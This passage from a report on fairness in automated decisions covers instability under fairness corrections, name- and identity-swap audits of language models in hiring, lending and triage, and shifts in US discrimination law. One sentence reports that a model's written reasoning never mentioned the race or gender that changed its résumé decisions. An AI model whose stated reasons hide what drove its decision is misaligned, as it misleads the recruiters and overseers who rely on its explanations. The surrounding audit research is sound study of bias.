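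Reject option classification changed the same people's decisions in every run, because it applies a fixed rule to a finished model. Separate thresholds were nearly as stable. LFR changed about 12% of decisions on Adult in a typical run, but only 2.4% of people had their decisions changed in all runs. Exponentiated gradient reduction makes its predictions partly at random, which probably explains why almost nobody had their decision changed in all runs on three of the four datasets.

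Most methods mainly changed the decisions of people whose original score was close to the threshold, where flips are also most common.

It is less clear whether it is unfair for different corrections to change decisions about different people. A bank that has to approve ten more women to reach parity must choose which ten, and several choices may be reasonable. Krco and colleagues accept that having many possible models is not necessarily a problem. They object to choosing one without checking whom it affects, because the people who lose out then have no explanation of why they were affected rather than others. They recommend that developers report how many decisions a correction changes, in which direction and for whom.

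Some of the instability would occur without any correction, since two ordinary networks trained on the same data also make different predictions for some people. Researchers have to compare a fairness method with repeated runs of an uncorrected model to find out how much instability the method adds.

### Decisions that depend on the random seed

In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten ordinary models on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then applied fairness methods to each model and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten results.

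One task was to predict the performance of American high-school students. The ten uncorrected random forests mostly agreed with one another. After a correction for equalized odds, the models had similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Predictions were stable across these models for about half of the students, but for 20% they were close to a coin flip.

Another task used records of 50,000 Brazilian students to predict whether they would do well in a humanities exam. The corrections reduced the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 28 percentage points to 4, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But exponentiated gradient reduction and reject option classification made scores more stable for half of the students and much less stable for the other half, which these figures don't show. Instability was about the same whether the researchers asked for a small or a large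 reduction in the gap.

It was not inevitable, however. A method called Leveraging produced models that agreed about 90% of the students.

These results probably overstate how much the corrections affected decisions. The uncorrected models give probabilities, while reject option classification gives a 0 or a 1. Long and colleagues observed that corrected scores in general tend to be close to 0 or 1. If an uncorrected model's score for a student varies between 0.48 and 0.52, the decision can change from run to run even though the score barely changes. A corrected model whose score varies between 0 and 1 changes the decision just as often, but its scores look far less stable.

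Reject option classification was perfectly stable for Krco and colleagues because they applied it to the same network each time. Long and colleagues applied it to ten different models, so it could pass on or magnify the differences between them.

Adding a fairness requirement can make models disagree more, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single threshold. Without the requirement, one threshold is the most accurate. The requirement can exclude that threshold and leave two others, one higher and one lower, that are equally accurate and equally fair. People who score between them are approved under one and refused under the other.

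They also proved that a group criterion alone puts little limit on disagreement. If m models each make errors on a share ε of the people in every group, they can give conflicting predictions to a share of people as large as

min(100%, m × ε)

For example, ten models might each be wrong about a different 10% of women and a different 10% of men. All ten would be equally accurate for both sexes, yet every person would get a wrong prediction from one model and a correct one from the other nine. This is the worst case, and models trained on the same data usually make many of the same errors.

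Averaging the scores of several models reduces the problem. For two separately trained averages of m models each, Long and colleagues proved that the probability of a person's two scores differing by at least ν is at most

4 · exp(−ν²m / 2)

The formula requires nearly 900 models to guarantee a difference below 0.1 with 95% probability. In practice, averaging 30 corrected models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on the American data, was enough to reduce the variation to the level of the uncorrected models. The gap between groups stayed small, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

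### Good recommendations for groups and for individuals

Recommender systems suggest things like films or jobs, and do not usually approve or refuse anyone. Researchers in this field often define fairness as giving users equally good recommendations. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) used this definition to compare fairness between groups with fairness between individuals.

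The researchers used four small open language models from 2024 to recommend films, jobs and music. They ran each model twice on each of three datasets, once with a prompt that gave only the user's past choices and once with a prompt that added three sensitive attributes, such as gender, age and occupation. For each user, they scored the top ten recommendations from 0 to 1 according to whether they matched items the user later chose, with more credit for matches near the top.

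They then measured how unequal these scores were, for example with the Gini index, which is often used for incomes. The index is 0 if all scores are equal and approaches 1 if one user gets everything. Suppose two women have scores of 0 and 1, and so do two men. Both groups average 0.5, so the Gini index between groups is 0, but between the four individuals it is 0.5.

The next table gives the results for the model GLM-4-9B when the prompt contains no sensitive attributes. Each group is a combination of all three attributes, which gives 12 groups for films, 36 for jobs and 29 for music.

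| Dataset | Users with at least one match | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 37.7% | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Jobs | 5.4% | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| Music | 65.8% | 0.162 | 0.462 |

The film and music recommendations were fairly equal between groups but much less equal between individuals, partly because averaging many users evens out their good and bad results. Inequality between groups also generally grew as the researchers divided people into more groups. This is expected, since the finest possible division puts each person in a separate group.

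Much of the inequality between individuals comes from recommendations that failed completely. The Gini index is always at least as large as the share of users with a score of 0. For films, 62.3% of users had no match, so the index was at least 0.623. For jobs, it was at least 0.946. These figures suggest that the recommendations were often poor, more than that the system favoured certain people.

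This comparison is between different users, who may have little in common, whereas a flip test changes one person's record. A later paper, *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), points out that unequal quality is not always unfair, because a person with unusual tastes or few past choices is harder to serve than someone who watches only popular films. It proposes a measure that gives more weight to differences between similar users. The measure can still favour a system that serves everyone badly. On a dataset of short videos, the least accurate of seven recommenders got the best fairness score.

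The two prompts in the 2025 study come closer to a flip test, but they add the sensitive attributes instead of changing them. Adding them generally made little difference to average quality, except that one model's average score for music recommendations fell from 0.31 to 0.21. A small average effect could still hide gains for some users and losses for others.

Rampisela and colleagues also checked whether group and individual measures ranked the eight runs in the same order. No pair of measures did so reliably. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), which summarises *Stairway to Fairness* among other papers, concludes that the fairest model for groups may not be the fairest for individuals. But this depends on the measure. With the Gini index, the same run was fairest for both groups and individuals on all three datasets. With the standard deviation, the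 fairest run for individuals on the film data was the one with the worst recommendations.

### How these findings relate to the flip test

Krco and colleagues' results agree with the flip-rate experiments that a model's parity is a poor guide to how it treats a particular person, and that the choice of method matters a great deal. But stability and flip rate favor different methods. Reject option classification changed the fewest decisions on three of the four datasets in the table and always affected the same people, yet it raised the flip rate in most earlier tests. Exponentiated gradient reduction lowered the flip rate in most tests but changed the most decisions, and usually different ones each time. A bank that wanted predictable decisions might therefore choose a method that often treats a woman differently from a man with the same record.

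Arbitrary decisions are a different wrong from the one the flip test measures. Suppose a bank trains ten attribute-blind models and five of them refuse a particular woman. All ten have a flip rate of 0. She could object that her result depended on which model the bank happened to use, but so could a man with the same record. Averaging the ten models would make her result more predictable. If all ten instead used sex and gave women lower scores, averaging would keep that disadvantage, and only a test that changed her recorded sex would reveal it.

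The recommendation study is about unequal quality of service, which can occur even when a model's output doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute. Neighbour scores are closer to the flip test, since both measure how one model treats similar people. But Zhao and Ng compared only methods for individual fairness, so we can't tell from their results whether training for group fairness makes people's predictions agree more or less with those of their neighbours.

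## Audits that change a name or a stated identity in text

Most of the experiments so far used tables with a column for sex or race, which a tester can change directly. Language models read text, and a résumé seldom states the applicant's race. An auditor therefore submits the same résumé, loan file or question twice, changing only a name, a sentence about the person or the pronouns, as SenSeI's developers did with biographies. If the answers are yes or no, the auditor can compute a flip rate directly. Longer answers can differ harmlessly, such as by addressing the user by another name, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires similar behaviour on the task instead of identical wording.

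### From human employers to language models

The method comes from studies of human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two of them. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of white Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) reported a gap of 1.6 points, based on about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

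Résumé studies of employers can only compare averages, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. With a language model, an auditor can submit the two versions in separate requests and see which individual decisions change, because the model retains nothing from the first request.

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. They had each of 14 models decide whether to call each candidate. The published counts give the gap and the flip rate, shown here for five of the models. A positive gap favours white names.

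| Model | Release | Gap in callbacks (points) | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. The thirteen later models either favoured Black names or had no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini looks neutral because it favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904, which nearly cancel out. Gemma-4-31B has a clear gap in favour of Black names, but swapping the name changed fewer of its decisions than for any of the other models.

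GPT-oss-120b also had almost no gap, but it called back only about 13% of candidates. Among pairs of equally qualified candidates where it called back at least one, it rejected the other roughly 60% of the time.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. But Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (*Bias in the Tails*, 2026) point out that modern systems can still answer the same prompt differently at such settings. Gao and colleagues did not repeat any prompts to see how often this happened.

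### What else a name changes

A name can suggest a person's age, social class, religion or country of origin as well as sex and race. If a model scores "Emily" higher than "Lakisha", it may be responding to any of these. It can also score two names from the same group differently.

An auditor can avoid some of the problems with names by stating the attribute directly. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested both approaches on 70 kinds of decision, from mortgages to work visas. Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 favoured women and people who were not white, and the effect was smaller when names conveyed race and gender than when the prompt stated them. The study measured average differences in the probability of a "yes", not the share of decisions that changed. Stating the attribute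 can also make the test less realistic, since few real applicants write their race on a résumé.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, also compared adding a name with stating an identity. They tested JEV, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options without writing text, on 572 real CVs that contained no names. Adding a line that identified the candidate as male lowered the candidate's average rank by 0.05 places, while adding a man's name lowered it by 0.37. The name evidently had an effect beyond indicating sex. The study used only two names per group, so the result may depend on the names chosen.

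A résumé can reveal a sensitive attribute even without a name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added an alumni group to anonymous résumés. Some models preferred graduates of Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, to graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige, so swapping them, like swapping names, can change more than the sensitive attribute. *Beyond the Name* (2026) sets up a more controlled test. It uses 620 versions of 20 nameless résumés, and versions of the same résumé differ only in a section headed "Additional Information". Every version lists English as the only language, because spoken languages are a well-known clue to a person's origin.

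### Separating the effect of a name from chance

Repeating identical prompts shows how many flips come from chance, but subtracting those flips can make a real effect look small. Suppose a model invites a person with probability p under a woman's name and q under a man's. One run of each version gives different decisions with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the woman's name and 2q(1 − q) for the man's. Subtracting the average of these two from the first leaves

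Extra flips due to the name = (p − q)²

If p is 50% and q is 70%, the two versions get different outputs 50% of the time, and identical prompts get different outputs 46% of the time on average. A disadvantage of 20 percentage points therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate, and one of 10 points adds 1. An audit that runs each version once can easily miss effects of this size. Running each version many times and comparing the two probabilities is a better test.

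Ul Haq and colleagues did repeat their prompts. Besides JEV, they tested Laya, an open model of the same type, and two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model scored the CVs from 0 to 100 against one job description in each of 11 occupations, and the top five in each occupation formed a shortlist. The researchers had the models score the unaltered CVs seven times, then added a gender, an ethnicity, a region of origin or a name to one CV at a time and checked whether shortlisted candidates dropped off the shortlist.

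| Model | Shortlist places that changed in identical reruns | Shortlisted candidates who dropped out after an identity edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

On average, neither OpenAI model scored any group more than 0.33 points out of 100 away from the reference group, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna dropped 37% of its shortlisted candidates when a line identified them as female, and also 37% when the line identified them as male. Nearly 30% of shortlist places changed when the model was rerun on unedited CVs, so most of this instability seems to have little to do with gender. The comparison with reruns is rough, however, because a rerun gave every CV in the pool a new score, while an identity edit changed only one.

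Identical reruns are not always a sufficient baseline. Adding almost any line, including one for the reference group, moved candidates down by a place or two in Laya's rankings. Laya always gives the same answer to the same text, so its rerun figure is zero, and against that baseline every such change would look like an effect of identity. A better comparison for such a model is an edit that should not matter. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) used typing errors, extra spaces and swaps between two names from the same group.

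*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models in ten areas, including lending, hiring and criminal justice. The baseline changes, which altered punctuation or replaced one word with a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions, while changing a name or stated identity changed 2.2%. Changing the prestige of a source, such as from Harvard to a community college, changed 5.8%. Each model saw only about 100 identity pairs, so GPT-5.2's rate of 2% means two changed decisions. A sample this small could miss a small effect of identity.

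The share of people affected also depends on who is counted. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) audited software that ranks job applicants and found that 1.6% to 3.2% of them crossed the top-ten boundary after an edit, which was within the study's 5% limit. But most applicants were never near the top ten. Among those who had been in it, roughly 8% to 16% dropped out.

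### The same mortgage in a different neighbourhood

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed a proxy instead of a name. They took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They submitted each one twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income replaced by those of a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar relative incomes, and the applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

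Agarwal and colleagues tested four small open models. The largest gap came from Llama-3.1-8B for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies that gave a white neighbourhood instead. They report only such gaps, not how many pairs received different decisions. Since the gap cannot exceed the share of decisions that changed, at least a fifth of these New York decisions changed. The share could be higher, because some applicants may have been refused only in the white neighbourhood.

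Mistral-7B refused applicants from minority and white neighbourhoods at almost the same rate, but it gave more reasons when it refused those from minority neighbourhoods. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited "other", a vague reason that a refused applicant can do little with, in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the same applications from white neighbourhoods. A flip test that records only approvals and refusals would miss this difference in reasons.

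The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, which lenders normally see, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood.

### Do corrections help individuals or only averages?

Developers have tried to correct language models by giving them instructions, hiding information from them, training them further and editing their internal representations. Most evaluations report only whether the average gap shrank.

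Tamkin and colleagues greatly reduced Claude 2.0's average differences by telling it that discrimination is illegal or asking it to think about how to avoid it. Such instructions worked less reliably in later studies. Karvonen and Marks's instructions kept the gap below 2 percentage points in simple hiring prompts, but stopped working when they added a real company's name, locations and description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. In the mortgage study, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

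*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) measured individual changes as well. It asked five models how urgently emergency patients needed care and changed the patient's gender. Instructions to be fair raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. The study also tried removing the patient's name, age and gender:

| Model | Flip rate before | Flip rate with identity removed |
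|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Removing identity moved DeepSeek-V3.1's female-to-male ratio, the study's measure of the direction of bias, from 2.15 to 1.00 (perfect balance), but hardly changed the flip rate. This balanced the results for women and men as groups without making individual results more consistent. Without identity, the two versions of a case should be almost the same text, so the remaining flips probably come from chance or from clues elsewhere in the record.

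*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers with those it gave when the prompt did not mention race or gender. Telling the model to ignore these traits mostly reduced the average bias but moved its answers further from those it gave when the traits were not mentioned. In some cases the model favoured a group before the instruction and disadvantaged it afterwards.

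Nghiem and colleagues found a similar pattern when one model summarised résumés and another judged the summaries. They gave each synthetic résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The summaries almost never contained the name. When GPT-4o-mini judged the résumés directly, some groups scored consistently higher than others, and 5.6% of name pairs led to different decisions. When it was given only the summary's last sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job, the differences between groups disappeared, but the share of name pairs that led to different decisions rose to 8.8%.

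The full four-sentence summary gave a lower flip rate, 4.4%, so summarising does not always make decisions less consistent. Chance also had a large effect. Of the cases where a new name most changed the tone of the last sentence, 72% to 88% also changed a lot when the researchers kept the name and changed only the random seed.

Basu and Chakraborty had the model extract facts, such as a credit score, and let a fixed rule make the decision. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate from 5.3% to 0.2% but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because GPT-5.2 extracted the facts inconsistently. These rates combine changes of identity, prestige and wording, so they do not show how much the effect of names alone changed. The study did not measure gaps between groups.

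The largest study of further training concerns ChatGPT, which can store a user's name and use it in later chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study by its developer OpenAI, generated answers to users' real questions under different names. Another language model judged whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. The researchers then subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

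Net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

The net rate is the share of response pairs that look stereotyped minus the share that look reversed. If ChatGPT suggested each of two careers half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of pairs would look stereotyped and a quarter reversed, so the net rate would correctly be zero. The subtraction also cancels real effects if names matter in opposite directions for different questions. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% over a random sample of questions and above 2% when the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories.

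Reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards preferred answers, reduced the net rate by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. Eloundou and colleagues do not report how many individual answers changed because of the name before and after this training. In one of their examples, an early version of GPT-4o-mini gave Melissa and Anthony different wrong answers to "44:4", while the finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Training that makes answers more accurate could therefore also make them more consistent, though one example is not enough to establish this.

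Karvonen and Marks edited the model itself. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The method works as follows:

1. Average the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction u, which represents race, and find the midpoint b between the two groups along it.
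3. When the model reads a résumé, move its activations v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of the activations along the direction, and u has length 1. The researchers did the same for gender. In realistic prompts, the intervention reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the preference for graduates of particular colleges, even though the directions came from texts that did not use colleges as a clue.

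The study gives no flip rates before and after the edit. The edit removes the average difference between the groups' activations, but a model could still represent race in other ways that help some candidates and harm others. In realistic prompts, the edit also raised the share of candidates whom Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%, more than closing the gap would explain. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level would raise the overall rate by only 6 points if the groups were equally large.

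The study reports a count of individual changes only for Claude 4 Sonnet without the edit. The model's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read only that reasoning would not have noticed the problem.

### Real systems and real applicants

A paired audit can show that a particular model, given a particular prompt, changes its output when the name changes. But an employer's system adds its own instructions, job criteria, cut-offs and often human review. The large effect of a company description in Karvonen and Marks's experiments suggests that a good result for the model alone is weak evidence about the finished system. Eloundou and colleagues came closest to testing a product in use, because they used real questions and ChatGPT's own way of storing names, but they tested only the first reply in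 each chat.

Real applicants differ in more than their names, and a name swap doesn't change proxies such as career breaks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in how groups of users write and what they ask about.

An audit's results also depend on which cases it uses. Lenders had refused all 8,373 applications in the mortgage study, so its refusal rates do not describe mortgage applicants in general. Nghiem and colleagues used synthetic résumés, which may be closer to or further from the cut-off than real ones. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) avoided this problem by altering real applications for teaching jobs in a large school district, and it found moderate differences by race and gender. An employer that wants to estimate how many of its own applicants are affected would have to run the test on their applications,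 with its own prompt and cut-off, and repeat it whenever the model changes.

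## How the law and the public judge decisions that depend on the attribute

The two main ideas in discrimination law roughly match individual and group fairness. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Europe, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A model appears to do this if its prediction changes when only that trait is changed. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. Measures such as demographic parity can reveal it.

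### Disparate treatment and the flip test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department, interprets this phrase to mean that the trait must have made a difference to the decision. The flip test checks whether the trait makes a difference to a model's output.

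An employer can break the law even if its model's predictions stay the same when only the recorded sex changes. For example, leaving sex out of the model and adding hair length in order to exclude women is intentional discrimination. A worker can also win a case by showing that sex was one motive for a decision. If the employer would have made the same decision without that motive, the worker can still win, but the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the worker.

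A model can be lawful even if changing only the sensitive attribute changes its prediction. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin if this is reasonably necessary to the normal running of the business, but it never lets an employer require a particular race. US credit rules let a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as being 62 or older does not count against an applicant.

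Intent makes a larger difference. A lender that sets two thresholds does so deliberately, but a language model can respond to names without anyone having planned it. When changing the name helps each group nearly as often as the other, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini, a rejected applicant might struggle to sue for either intentional discrimination or unequal outcomes, because the employer had no discriminatory motive and the groups' callback rates are almost equal.

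European law does not require intent for direct discrimination. Under the European Union's race equality directive of 2000, a court compares how a person is treated with how another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" let the court use a hypothetical person for the comparison, much as a tester creates an altered copy. Direct discrimination can also cover exact proxies, such as the British retirement age. A test that flips only the sex field would miss these proxies.

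In the EU, accurate statistics do not always justify a decision that depends on a sensitive attribute. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums if reliable data supported the difference.

### Disparate impact and group measures

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

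Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The employer described earlier, who applies one threshold to everyone, interviews women at 60% of the men's rate, well below the 80% rule of thumb. For a woman who sues, this gap supports only the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the score predicts job performance, the employer has a defence, and she would then have to propose an alternative such as the model that uses only the skills test. If that model is less accurate, a court may decide that it is not equally effective. Disparate impact law therefore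 permits gaps that demographic parity does not.

Equal results overall are not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency's written test excluded a larger share of black candidates than white ones, but the agency then promoted a larger share of the black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the promotion figures did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. A company could face the same problem if it used a biased model to screen applicants and balanced the numbers afterwards.

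European law treats indirect discrimination similarly. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### Separate thresholds in an American court

Suppose the employer now interviews men who score above 0.6 and women who score above 0.4. A man with a score of 0.5 has a strong claim for disparate treatment, since he would have got an interview as a woman. The 1991 law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores applicants would probably count as a test. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups do not face an extra burden of proof, so the man would need no more evidence than a woman in his position.

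The employer might reply that it wanted to avoid a disparate-impact claim by women. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits this defence. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. Fearing a lawsuit, the city threw out the results, and the high scorers lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. To justify it, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and unequal results alone are not enough.

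In the example, the employer would need evidence that its score was unrelated to the job or that an equally good alternative was available. But with that evidence, it could replace the score and would not need a second threshold.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made corrections by race harder to defend. The Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that could count an applicant's race in their favour. The Court reasoned that equal protection cannot mean one thing for one person and something else for a person of another colour, in a passage quoted by the federal housing department (HUD, 2026). The flip test rests on a similar principle. However, the case did not concern employers or lenders, and the Constitution restricts the use of sex less strictly than the use of race.

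The Supreme Court has not overruled its 1979 and 1987 decisions allowing employers some voluntary affirmative action, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that later cases have undermined them. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action.

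American credit law allows "special purpose credit programs" for people who might otherwise not get loans, and some lenders used to define these by race or sex. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of April 2026 bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. A bank that sets a lower threshold for women can no longer rely on the exception.

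### Using the attribute only in training

One argument that corrections are legal if they use the attribute only in training is that nobody loses a job or a loan because of their recorded sex. *Ricci* offers some support, because the Court accepted that an employer may think about how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity, as long as it does so before using the test.

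The third step of a disparate-impact case also supports this argument. A court can hold an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be odd if the employer were not allowed to look for one. To tell which of two models is less discriminatory, the employer has to know how each affects women and men.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. That refusal left in place an appeals court decision upholding the policy, so the stricter view is not settled law.

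Lipton and colleagues object that such models can favour a group through proxies, which also limits the argument from training. That argument seems much stronger when a company drops a feature that adds little to accuracy than when a model learns to favour people it predicts are women.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The order aims to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible", according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order cannot repeal laws passed by Congress, so its effect depends on whether the protection comes from a statute.

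| Area | Source of disparate-impact protection | Federal position | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | EEOC no longer brings these cases | Still possible |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | HUD proposed to remove its rule in January 2026 | Still possible |
| Credit | Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB removed the protection in April 2026 | Uncertain |
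| Federally funded programmes | Agencies' rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Several departments have removed theirs | Not possible since 2001 |

On 30 September 2025, the EEOC stopped investigating employment complaints based only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The Justice Department's opinion of 9 June 2026 treats disparate impact as a way of uncovering probable intentional discrimination, and makes it much easier for employers to defend their practices. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as related to the job unless shown otherwise, and a practice would only have to be a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Almost any model that helps to predict performance would meet that standard.

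The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and workers can still bring their own cases. The EEOC also wants to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule of thumb. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

In credit, the CFPB's rule removed the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977, and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Two groups sued on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. It was the second lawsuit against the rule. If a court finds that the Act itself covers disparate impact, the CFPB cannot remove that protection by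 changing its own rules.

In August 2026, HUD also proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department had made the same change in December 2025, and the Transportation and Education Departments followed in June and July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026; ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department.

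The administration mainly argues that fear of disparate-impact lawsuits pushes organisations to balance their results by race, and that doing so is itself discrimination. The flip-rate experiments support this concern for some corrections but not all, so an organisation can reduce its gap without using separate thresholds.

### State laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* reports that Illinois added disparate impact to its Human Rights Act on 31 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027, and that New Jersey and New York adopted protections in late 2025. A similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general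 announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing existing civil rights protections.

State laws on AI differ in the same way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, while a Texas law that took effect at the same time prohibits AI systems only if someone develops or deploys them intending to discriminate unlawfully. The National Law Review compares the two laws. If a company's attribute-blind hiring model selected far fewer women than men, but nobody designed it to exclude women, the company would probably comply with the Texas law but might have to justify the model in Illinois.

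An Illinois employer can't solve this problem with separate thresholds, because Title VII still forbids them. The safest option is probably to look for an attribute-blind model that predicts equally well and has a smaller gap. The proofs discussed earlier suggest that such a model may not always exist, and that looking for one can lead to heavier use of proxies.

The federal government may also challenge state protections. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes that the president ordered the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws. Employers may use the constitutional arguments in the Justice Department's opinion against these laws, although the opinion does not repeal them.

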